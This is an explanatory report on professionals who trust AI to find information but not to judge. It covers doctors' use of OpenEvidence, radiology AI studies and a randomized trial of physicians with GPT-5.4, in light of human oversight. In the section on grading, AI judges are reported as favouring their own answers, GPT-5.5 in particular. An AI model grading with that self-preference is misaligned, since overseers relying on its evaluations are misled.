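# Professionals who trust AI to find information but not to judge, and what this means for human oversight

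## What it means to trust AI to find but not to judge

Selective trust in artificial intelligence means trusting an AI system with some types of task but not others. Doctors, lawyers, consultants and journalists often let a chatbot or document-search tool find and summarize information, but weigh that information and make the decisions and recommendations themselves. This matters for safety because employers, courts and regulators count on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, and the mistakes a person can catch depend on which parts of the work they still do.

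Suppose a doctor has a patient with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys who needs a drug to prevent blood clots. The doctor asks an AI system which drug the trials support. Getting from that question to a prescription takes five steps. Someone has to search for the trials, select the ones that bear on patients with weak kidneys, and summarize how many patients each trial included, which drug it tested, and how many strokes and bleeds occurred. Someone then has to weigh the results, because a drug that prevents more strokes may also cause more bleeding, and a trial that excluded people with kidneys as weak as this patient's may be a poor guide to her case. Finally, someone decides what to prescribe.

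Retrieval means finding, selecting, extracting and summarizing information that already exists. Judgment means weighing information to reach a diagnosis, prediction, choice or recommendation. A doctor who has AI search for, select and summarize information has delegated retrieval and kept judgment, at least formally.

### Where finding shades into judging

The summary is hard to classify as finding or judging. It draws on existing trials, so it counts as retrieval, but whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out. If it opens with the strokes prevented and mentions the kidney exclusion only in the last line, or not at all, it biases the doctor's judgment before the doctor starts weighing the evidence.

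Chatbots make this harder to notice. A conventional web search gives the doctor a list of documents to compare, while a chatbot usually gives a finished answer first. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, point out that the same assistant may generate a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence behind it. They studied logged conversations in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot's answer invoked research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of these cases and contained a web address in 1.33%. A source-grounded system, which searches a document collection and cites it in the answer, gives the doctor more to inspect, but someone still has to open the citation to learn whether it supports the sentence.

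In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted what a machine can do for a person into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. In the doctor's case, acquisition covers the search and the selection of sources. Analysis covers the summary and part of the weighing. Decision selection is the choice of drug, and action implementation would be sending the prescription to the pharmacy.

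The boundary between retrieval and judgment therefore falls within the analysis stage. In the model, a table of trial results and a patient's computed risk of bleeding within a year are both "analysis". The table is retrieval, but the risk is a prediction and so a judgment, even though the two may be displayed in the same way on the same screen.

Professionals who use AI to find information but make the decisions themselves work in a way close to what some engineers recommend. In a paper on how soldiers should supervise robotic vehicles, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo proposed a high level of automation for acquiring and analyzing information, and treated the automation of decisions separately. Experimenters can test such advice by automating one stage at a time.

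### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the machine's output. The two often go together, but workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the machine also affect whether people rely on it. For example, a doctor with a full waiting room may copy a dose from a chatbot despite distrusting it.

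Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated AI poorly as a source of knowledge but still relied on it heavily, because it was easy to reach and asking it carried no social risk. One student knew that it made mistakes but could check it in private, and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system for a task and how reliable it is at that task. Suppose a system gets drug doses right 99 times in 100 and drug interactions right 60 times in 100. A doctor who spot-checks the doses and looks up every interaction is well calibrated. Lee and See apply the word to trust. They use the term "functional specificity" for trust that varies in this way from one function to another, and they regard it as a good thing. Trust that follows the strengths of each part of a system protects people better than one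 overall impression. But the differences in trust have to follow real differences in capability, and a doctor's sharp distinction between search and recommendation may not match them.

Calibration can fail in either direction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A doctor over-relies by prescribing a drug that the system wrongly recommended, and under-relies by dismissing its correct warning about a dose. Because the definitions apply to each decision separately, the same doctor can do both.

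Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a doctor approves a suggested dose without opening the patient's kidney results. It can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to find, say or do something that one should have. For example, a summary leaves out the one trial in which the drug harmed patients with weak kidneys, so the doctor never learns of it. An error of commission is stating or recommending something wrong, as when the system proposes the full dose for a patient who needs half, and the doctor prescribes it. In both examples, the machine errs first, and the doctor makes the same error by not catching it.

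An experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, shows that how much people say they trust an automated aid may reveal little about how much they rely on it. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for 6 others.

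On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the 6 silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges or the map contradicted those instructions. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. On a questionnaire about trust, they would have appeared too skeptical, but in practice they relied on the aid too much. The aid still helped them overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it, which is partly why it is so hard to argue people out of over-reliance.

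Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. So a professional's sincere statement that AI should not make the decision is weak evidence that AI isn't making it.

The silent events are also the closest parallel to delegated retrieval. A reader can see a wrong recommendation and doubt it, but nothing on the screen shows that a trial is missing, and the only sure way to discover the gap is to repeat the search. Researchers call the time and skill needed to find out whether an output is right its verification cost. Checking that a search is complete can take nearly as much time and skill as the original work.

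### The same division across professions

Consultants and accountants describe a similar split. Solon and McBurney, writing in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, report on interviews by King's College London with senior managers and partners at 11 professional service firms, from global names to boutiques. These practitioners mainly use generative AI for the middle of a task, after people with expertise in the field have framed the problem and written the prompts. People then assess the output. Many interviewees had a 20-60-20 rule of thumb, in which humans do the first and last fifth of a task and AI does the 60% in between. They said this was because the models lack context and hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that read like true ones.

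The middle 60% only loosely fits "find but not judge", because it includes drafting as well as research. The interviewees said that clients pay for human insight and accountability, and that firms could not justify high fees for advice that came mostly from AI. That may well be true, but a partner in such a firm has a financial reason to say it.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of professions. It draws on interviews with 16 people in the United States: four from journalism, two from law, six from medicine and four from public health and welfare. Nine of them, all outside medicine, brought up AI for "e-discovery", the gathering, organizing and analyzing of digital records. The journalism participants found it extremely helpful. Participants were less receptive to tools that judge. One from law objected to the computed scores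 that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will re-offend, arguing that a defense lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a score.

The lawyers had reservations even about using AI to find information. The same participant thought that something is lost when no junior lawyer has read every document in a case, because a lawyer sometimes picks out a page that an algorithm would have ranked as irrelevant. Selecting documents involves many small judgments about relevance.

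Medicine did not fit the pattern, because clinicians were declining to use AI for retrieval as well as judgment. They told the researchers that AI tools for searching a patient's history are seldom used in practice. They doubted that the tools added value, already had validated risk scores, and worried about who would be liable. One participant pointed out that clinicians carry malpractice insurance and algorithms do not. But these answers concerned patients' own records, and doctors may feel differently about using AI to search published trials.

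People seem to accept some AI outputs partly because they are easy to check. A public health worker was content to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas, because a wrong formula fails when someone types it in. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that people may see a model as more trustworthy where its errors are easy to spot. If so, some apparent distrust of machine judgment may be dislike of outputs that nobody can test before acting on them.

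Sixteen interviews are limited evidence, and research was the main expertise of five participants, including one of the two from law. The interviews show that selective trust occurs in several professions and what reasons people give for it, but they cannot show how common it is.

Software engineers seem to be more careful when judging AI output than when relying on AI to find information. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reports that the engineers in its sample generally relied on AI appropriately when evaluating its output, but increasingly turned to language models for information ahead of documentation or colleagues. An engineer can test every line of generated code and still not learn about a better approach that the model left out.

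Research on the wider public suggests that people accept AI's judgment on some tasks. MIT Sloan, a business school, describes a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. One example was forecasting a product's sales, which takes judgment. Choosing a drug for a particular patient is highly personal, which may be why doctors keep that decision for themselves.

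In another meta-analysis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They propose that this aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it, which is a reason for caution about all such findings.

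### Three questions and three kinds of evidence

Anyone who counts on people to supervise AI needs to know whether their distrust of its judgment is well calibrated. A professional who rejects good recommendations while accepting poor searches trusts AI with the wrong task. It also matters whether the distrust lasts, because models improve and participants in all four of the fields that Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues covered described warming to AI tools with exposure. Human oversight is a person's duty and ability to notice, correct or stop an AI system's errors, and it is unclear what an overseer can check if they see only what the system found.

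Surveys and interviews record what people say, so they are the natural way to learn about attitudes and reasons. But the students in Skitka's study show how misleading those answers can be about what people do.

Biswas and Lin used logs of 489,283 exchanges, each pairing an AI answer with the user's next message. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The other users continued without visible objection, but they did not necessarily believe the answer. The logs don't record private beliefs, later decisions or clicks on sources, so a user who silently looked up the original document could be counted as accepting the answer. They also come from users of public chatbots in general, so they are weak evidence of how lawyers or doctors behave at work.

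Only a trial with known right answers can show whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, but these trials rarely test experienced people. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies of human decisions with AI that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience in the field or with AI. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI instead of running a real system. The most exact measurements of reliance therefore come mostly from people who lack the expertise that professionals give as their reason for making the judgments themselves.

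## Doctors: rapid growth in literature summaries, slow growth in diagnosis

Doctors have taken up AI for summarizing medical research much faster than for making diagnoses. The best figures come from the American Medical Association (AMA), which has surveyed US physicians about AI three times. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Of these, 1,342 answered the question "Which, if any, of these AI use cases do you currently incorporate into your ..." They could choose any number of the 17 uses listed. The earlier results, which the AMA reported in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, come from 1,081 physicians in 2023 and 1,183 in 2024.

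| Use of AI in the physician's practice | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

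In 2023, nearly twice as many physicians used AI to help with diagnosis as to summarize research. By 2026, summarizing research was more than twice as common a use as diagnosis. Clinicians told Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues that AI tools for searching a patient's history are seldom used, but the use of AI for chart summaries also grew quickly, so this may already be changing.

The AMA changed the survey in 2024, adding an option for physicians who did not know which AI tools their practice offered, and again in 2026, when it expanded the list of uses from 15 to 17 and began counting some incomplete questionnaires. It warns that these changes limit strict comparison between years, but they are unlikely to explain why the figure in one row of the table tripled in two years while another rose by five points. They do affect the AMA's headline figure that over 80% of physicians use AI, because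 9 of its 81 percentage points are physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

The bigger problem is that the question measures use, and low use can have causes other than distrust. Hospitals often buy diagnostic AI as an add-on to their scanners, so physicians whose hospitals haven't bought it can't report using it, whereas they need only a chatbot to summarize research. The physicians in the 2026 survey also expected AI's greatest benefits to be in work efficiency and diagnostic ability, which would be odd if they distrusted its diagnoses. Among those who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% already used it or expected to start within the year, compared with 70% for research summaries.

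The survey questions that come closest to measuring selective trust are about patients' use of AI. Sixty-four percent of physicians wanted patients to use AI for general health questions at least sometimes, but 49% would rarely or never want them to use it to interpret pathology results. This is a clear line between information and judgment, but physicians may draw it because patients can't check the interpretation, and may draw it elsewhere for their own use of AI.

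The top row also includes standards of care, which set out what a competent doctor should do in a given situation, so a summary of one is close to a recommendation. A physician who asks a chatbot how to treat a patient would probably tick "summaries of medical research and standards of care", because the question doesn't feel like assistive diagnosis. Some of the growth in retrieval may therefore come from doctors asking AI for advice.

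### What doctors ask the search tool

OpenEvidence is a source-grounded chatbot that answers clinicians' medical questions with citations to the literature. It is free to anyone with the identification number that the US government issues to licensed providers. Advertising by drug and medical-device companies pays for it. It licenses content from leading journals, including the AMA's JAMA Network journals. The AMA disclosed that agreement in its article on the 2026 survey, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

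Anupam Jena, an internist at Massachusetts General Hospital, is studying 90 million queries that doctors have sent to OpenEvidence since 2024. He told NBC News in May 2026 that about 60% of searches concern clinical decisions. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which summarizes the NBC report, a physician typically describes a patient's profile and other conditions and then asks what to do, which is a request for judgment as this report uses the term.

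Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, which also draws on NBC, reports that about 65% of US doctors used the tool across almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. These figures come from the company, and 65% is well above the 39% of doctors who told the AMA a few months earlier that they used AI for research summaries. The company may count anyone who logs in, while doctors who use the tool only occasionally may not consider it part of their practice.

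Jena gave the 60% figure in an interview while the analysis was still under way, and "clinical decisions" is a broad category. A small public sample gives a better idea of what that category may contain. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues, including Jena, released 620 questions that physicians sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. The paper lists 20 of them, chosen at random. By a rough count, ten ask for a fact, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, and ten ask what a doctor should do. The sample can't confirm the 60% figure because the researchers drew equally from each specialty, made sure half the questions included patient details, and left out follow-up questions and requests for paperwork.

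The ten questions about what to do can require different amounts of judgment from the tool. One physician asked how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar in a patient with prediabetes. If a guideline covers that, a committee of experts has already weighed the options, and the tool only has to find the committee's conclusion. Another physician asked which antifungal cream best suits an infected skin fold that also contains a chronic draining wound. If no guideline covers that combination, the tool has to weigh the options itself. Both answers would arrive in the same format, so a doctor would have to read the sources to know whether a committee or the tool had made the judgment.

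### How a lookup tool comes to give advice

Many doctors describe medical chatbots as reference tools. Jared Dashevsky, a resident physician at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, told a reporter in an article carried by KION that keeping up with new research would take 18 hours a day. That is a good reason to delegate retrieval, but delegation can spread beyond retrieval without anyone deciding that it should.

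A doctor treating a patient with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys might first ask a chatbot which trials compared the available drugs. If the answer is useful and the citations are accurate, the doctor may add the patient's age and kidney function next time to save a step. The chatbot can then narrow the results to the relevant trials, which is still mostly retrieval. But once the question describes a patient, it is natural to end with "what should I give her?" The chatbot will answer that just as readily, so the doctor can go from looking things up to asking for a recommendation in the same text box.

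Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, took a similar route. He told The New York Times that he was skeptical of AI but reassured that OpenEvidence relied on peer-reviewed information. He began with factual questions and now treats the app as "a consultant, a thought partner". Long's trust started with the sources, which are a weaker reason to trust a recommendation than to trust a fact. A citation can show that a trial found more bleeding with one drug, but not whether the bleeding matters more than the strokes prevented in a particular patient.

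OpenEvidence encourages the wider use. When its tool passed one million uses in a day in March 2026, the company called them "clinical consultations" and described the tool as a partner in decisions that save lives (OpenEvidence, 2026).

Some doctors separate looking up information from asking for a judgment, though they may still use AI for both. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, prefers OpenEvidence but said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation it made for every patient. Both spoke to Spichak (2026) for *Generalist Versus Specialist*, an article about which kind of tool gives better answers.

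### Two tests with opposite winners

That question became a public quarrel in June 2026, when two studies reached opposite results within weeks of each other.

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical reference tool, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions, and HealthBench, a public set of health conversations that OpenAI built. In the first draft, the only grader on HealthBench was an OpenAI model, which was marking another OpenAI model's answers. A peer reviewer called this circular and complained that no physician had rated anything. The team then replaced the single grader with a panel of the three general models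 being tested, and added a test with physicians.

The test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal version of GPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Among the general models, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate, the two clinical tools. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Part of the gap was due to style, as OpenEvidence's score of 2.84 for clarity lowered its average. No system produced significantly more harmful content or invented facts than the others.

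Feng and colleagues used the 620 questions from OpenEvidence to compare it with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each physician saw two anonymous answers to a question from their own specialty and said which was better on five measures, with ties allowed. The main result was the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude and Gemini scored near zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. Many comparisons were close. Physicians called OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude 38.1% of the time. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points.

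Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the *Nature Medicine* paper. According to Spichak, the company says the authors did not disclose that they had asked to use its software to power their own medical AI and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the authors, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and journal required. In the other study, OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran it and paid the physicians. The authors have no affiliation with the company, and Feng did the statistics without knowing which system was which. But only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed, about 1 in 80, completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts and favored it more strongly than the rest did, although it also won among physicians without accounts.

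The source of the questions may explain much of the conflict. GPT-type models won when the questions came from NYU Langone doctors who had chosen to ask a GPT model, and OpenEvidence won when they came from doctors who had chosen OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good at and bring it those questions. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) fits the same pattern. It reports 1,315 side-by-side ratings in which physicians who had a preference chose the company's own DoxGPT more than twice as often as its rivals.

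Results also depend on who does the grading. On HealthBench questions, the general models won when AI models graded the answers, but OpenEvidence won when Feng and colleagues had physicians grade them. The model versions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. But Feng's team also asked three AI models to repeat the physicians' task, and their combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.07), even though the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on the winner. GPT-5.5 in particular favored its own answers. These findings are a good reason to give the AI-graded half of the *Nature Medicine* study little weight. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has since reused the 620 questions to study how medical AI judges favor themselves.

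In Feng's results, OpenEvidence's lead was largest on source quality (+38.8), the measure closest to retrieval, and smallest on accuracy. A third of the physicians saw the answers with citations attached, and in that group its lead on accuracy rose from 24.7 to 35.7, although the answers themselves were the same. The groups were small, and the citation style may have revealed which system was which, but the result suggests that visible sources make the same recommendation look more correct.

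None of these tests shows that a recommendation was right for a patient. The physicians in Feng's study took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five measures, enough time to form a preference but hardly enough to check the literature. A randomized trial, in which some doctors get such a tool and others work without it, would better show whether it improves their decisions.

### Why two radiology departments ignored the machine

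Radiologists have worked for years with AI that gives a judgment on every case. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses in three departments. One department looked for lung cancer, one looked for breast cancer, and one estimated the "bone age" of children who were growing slowly.

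In each department, a radiologist studied the images, formed an opinion and only then looked at the AI's result. All three tools had performed well in published tests, but their results came with no explanation. Each tool's results differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases observed, which the radiologists found frustrating. Only the lung radiologists consistently used the results in their final diagnoses.

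When the tool circled a spot that a lung radiologist had not marked, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and pulled up older scans to see whether the spot had grown. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule, the small lump that may be cancer, stops abruptly. The radiologists never learned why the tool had circled a spot, but these checks, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", let them find out whether it was right and gave them a reason to accept or reject the result. One radiologist, faced with three unexpected circles, accepted two and overruled the third.

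The breast radiologists had less time, with each evaluating over 100 patients a day at under three minutes a case. When the tool marked something they had already judged normal, they glanced at it and moved on. Years of false alarms had convinced them that the marks were not worth the effort, and one said, "I blow so many things off." They also ignored the tool when it didn't mark something that worried them, because they didn't think the lack of a mark could justify skipping a biopsy.

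The children's radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly, and they had little to check the tool against. They estimated bone age by comparing one X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as 6 years and 4 months, finer than the textbook allowed. When the tool disagreed with a radiologist, the radiologist could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and rarely changed their mind. Some of these disagreements may not have mattered, since in published tests the tool and radiologists had agreed in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal.

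Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: how far the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other evidence was. The first reason fits the division between finding and judging fairly well. Lung radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and the tool gave them more places to look. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it, and another mark on the image did not help them decide. The bone-age tool offered only a conclusion. On this reading, the radiologists used a tool when it gave them something to examine rather than a conclusion they couldn't test.

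The researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes, so they could not tell which department was right, or whether the breast radiologists were ignoring unhelpful results or good advice. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged the spot benign. The tool may have been right, and the patient may have had an unnecessary test.

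Radiology's AI tools are also old, and Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. But better tools don't ensure that doctors trust them the right amount. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes radiologists who still either disregard AI suggestions or rely on them too much.

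The breast and bone-age radiologists at least formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's, so they could tell when the two disagreed. Users of a medical chatbot often lack this safeguard. A doctor who types in a patient's details and asks what to do may not have formed a view yet, and so would have no disagreement to prompt a second look.

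## A randomized study of doctors given a strong model

Doctors write better treatment plans when they can consult a strong AI model, but they leave out many of its good suggestions. The most detailed evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, heavily revised in July 2026). The paper introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a scoring system, to measure how much harm an AI system's advice could do. It then reports a trial in which 101 doctors worked on the same cases with and without AI.

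### How the benchmark scores a plan

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California. A primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient, and the specialist answers from the patient's record. One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants her next dose, which is due in two weeks, and her doctor asks whether she can have it.

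GPT-5.5 cited guidance that patients should stop the drug after a reaction this severe, and recommended holding the dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that she had no alternatives and wished to continue, so it proposed a slower infusion with drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as stronger. Both models made a judgment, but GPT-5.5 based its judgment on a rule it first had to retrieve.

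The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could recognize the patients. They also made ten variants of each case by changing facts that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness. Every system did worse on the variants.

To list what a doctor might do in each case, the researchers had eight language models propose good and bad actions, then merged the 17,278 proposals into 4,249. Three of 29 participating physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a plan should include the action, and 3 or less means it shouldn't. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means carrying it out could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

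Each plan then gets a precision score and a recall score. Precision falls when the plan recommends things it shouldn't (errors of commission), and recall falls when it leaves out things it should include (errors of omission). Both scores weight actions by the seriousness of their consequences: 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the systems stable, so they don't mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

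Here is a simplified, invented example, using the patient with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys:

| Action | Should the plan include it? | Weight | Does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a blood thinner at a dose suited to weak kidneys | Yes | 24 | No |
| Recheck kidney function | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| Explain the warning signs of bleeding | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Ask about over-the-counter painkillers | Yes | 1 | Yes |
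| Add daily aspirin | No | 8 | Yes |

If every action counted equally, this plan would look decent, with three of the four right actions and one wrong one. With the weights, it gets 10 of the 34 points available for right actions, so its recall is 29%. Its recommendations carry 18 points, 10 of them for right actions, so its precision is 56%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (twice their product divided by their sum), which stays low if either one is low. This plan's F1 score is 38%, and adding the blood thinner would raise it to 89%.

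An AI grader compared each plan with the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it.

### What the AI systems left out

Wu and colleagues evaluated 20 notable language models and four source-grounded clinical tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

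Doing nothing can only produce errors of omission, so 37% is also the share of cases with at least one action that all three physicians considered critical. Over 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were also omissions. The weakest system therefore probably missed a critical action in about half of the cases that had one, and the best system in fewer than one in ten.

These rates are calculated as if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, so they don't predict how many patients would be harmed. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a good doctor might arrange without a reminder. A missing critical test is more dangerous, because a doctor who doesn't already know the test is needed may never notice that it's missing.

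The four clinical tools did better than the best general models. This adds a third result to the two conflicting studies of OpenEvidence and avoids one of their problems, because the cases didn't come from people who had already chosen one of the tools. General models had also proposed the actions and graded the answers, so any resulting bias should have favored the general models. The clinical tools may have done better because they look things up before recommending anything, but their makers have also given them detailed instructions on giving medical advice, which may have helped. When the researchers also asked for complete answers, general models improved and clinical tools got worse.

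The companies have been quick to publicize the results. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's tool ranked first, with an F1 score of 86.15% and a 2.9% rate of severe errors. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical tools.

### Doctors with and without GPT-5.4

The trial tested what happens when the model advises a doctor, who then decides on the plan. The 101 participants were experienced physicians from across the United States, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Doctors like these would normally send such a question to a specialist. Of the participants, 47 said they used AI often or daily.

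Each doctor wrote plans for six cases. For two, they could use internet searches and medical references but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, which in April 2026 was the highest-scoring model when models were asked for a short but complete answer. For the last two, they could use anything, including other chatbots and clinical AI tools. Because each doctor worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), a difference between conditions can't simply mean that one group had better doctors. The researchers varied the order to limit the effects of practice and fatigue. The trial produced 606 plans, and the same AI grader scored them against the same lists of actions.

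Doctors scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The gap was larger when they compared plans by whether the doctor had used AI, but that comparison is less reliable because better doctors may be more willing to use AI or may use it on different cases.

Even with help, the doctors scored below leading models working alone. To see why, the researchers examined all 222 conversations with the GPT-5.4 assistant and compared its suggestions with the plan that the doctor then wrote. Doctors left out many appropriate actions that the model had suggested, but they also included appropriate actions that it had missed. If they had added everything the model suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the model's answers in those conversations.

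So the doctors' knowledge was useful even alongside a model that scored higher than they did. But the best strategy in this calculation is to accept every suggestion without evaluating it. That works on average if most suggestions are good, and it removes the check the doctor is there to provide.

### Why doctors left good suggestions out

The doctors had correct suggestions on the screen and didn't use them, so they may not have trusted the model's judgment. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. The 222 conversations came from only 72 of the 101 doctors. The other 29 never sent the assistant a message, although some of them may have used other AI tools.

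But doctors may have left suggestions out without rejecting them. The trial recorded what they wrote, not what they thought of each suggestion, and several other explanations fit the results.

One possible explanation is that the doctors hardly used the model. Conversations averaged 1.8 exchanges, and the longest had nine. Yet doctors who sent more messages didn't score higher, perhaps because one message containing the whole case is enough to get a full plan. Brief use could explain why doctors didn't get more suggestions from the model, but not why they dropped the ones it made.

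Time and effort are more plausible explanations. A model can produce a long list of actions in seconds, but the doctor has to read it, decide on each item and write up the plan. Someone working through six cases for a study may stop once they have an answer to the main problem. The researchers didn't vary the time available, so the trial can't show how much this mattered.

Doctors also write differently from chatbots. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner may assume that someone will explain the warning signs of bleeding and not write that down, which the strict grader would count as an omission. The doctors got nearly the same request for completeness as the models, which weakens this explanation. But Wu and colleagues think it plausible that neither the doctors nor the models saw all of the counseling and follow-up as their job, even when told to include it.

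The scoring also rewards completeness. Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision, so most had more to gain from adding right actions than from removing wrong ones. This makes it less surprising that combining two plans beat either one. But the weights limit how much the reward for completeness can explain the results. In the example above, a plan with the blood thinner and the kidney test but neither mild item would still have a recall of 94%. Doctors who skipped trivial items would lose little unless they skipped a great many, or the specialists had rated those items as more than trivial. Wu and colleagues also rescored the models with whole categories left out, such as counseling, and the rankings hardly changed, but that check didn't compare the models with doctors.

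A follow-up study could separate these explanations by showing doctors the suggestions they left out and asking why. "I disagree" would point to distrust, "I didn't see it" to lack of time, and "that goes without saying" to writing style. Without those answers, the trial is good evidence that doctors under-relied on the model, at least as the specialists defined a right action, but much weaker evidence that they distrusted it. The habit of forming an opinion first may also matter, since a doctor who already has a plan may take only one or two additions from a long answer.

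The condition in which doctors could choose their tools doesn't settle the question either. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors in that condition used its tool for 22.3% of their plans, compared with 19.8% for all other outside chatbots combined, and presented this as a measure of trust. But doctors may have chosen it out of habit, and they could have used it to look up a dose rather than to ask for a plan.

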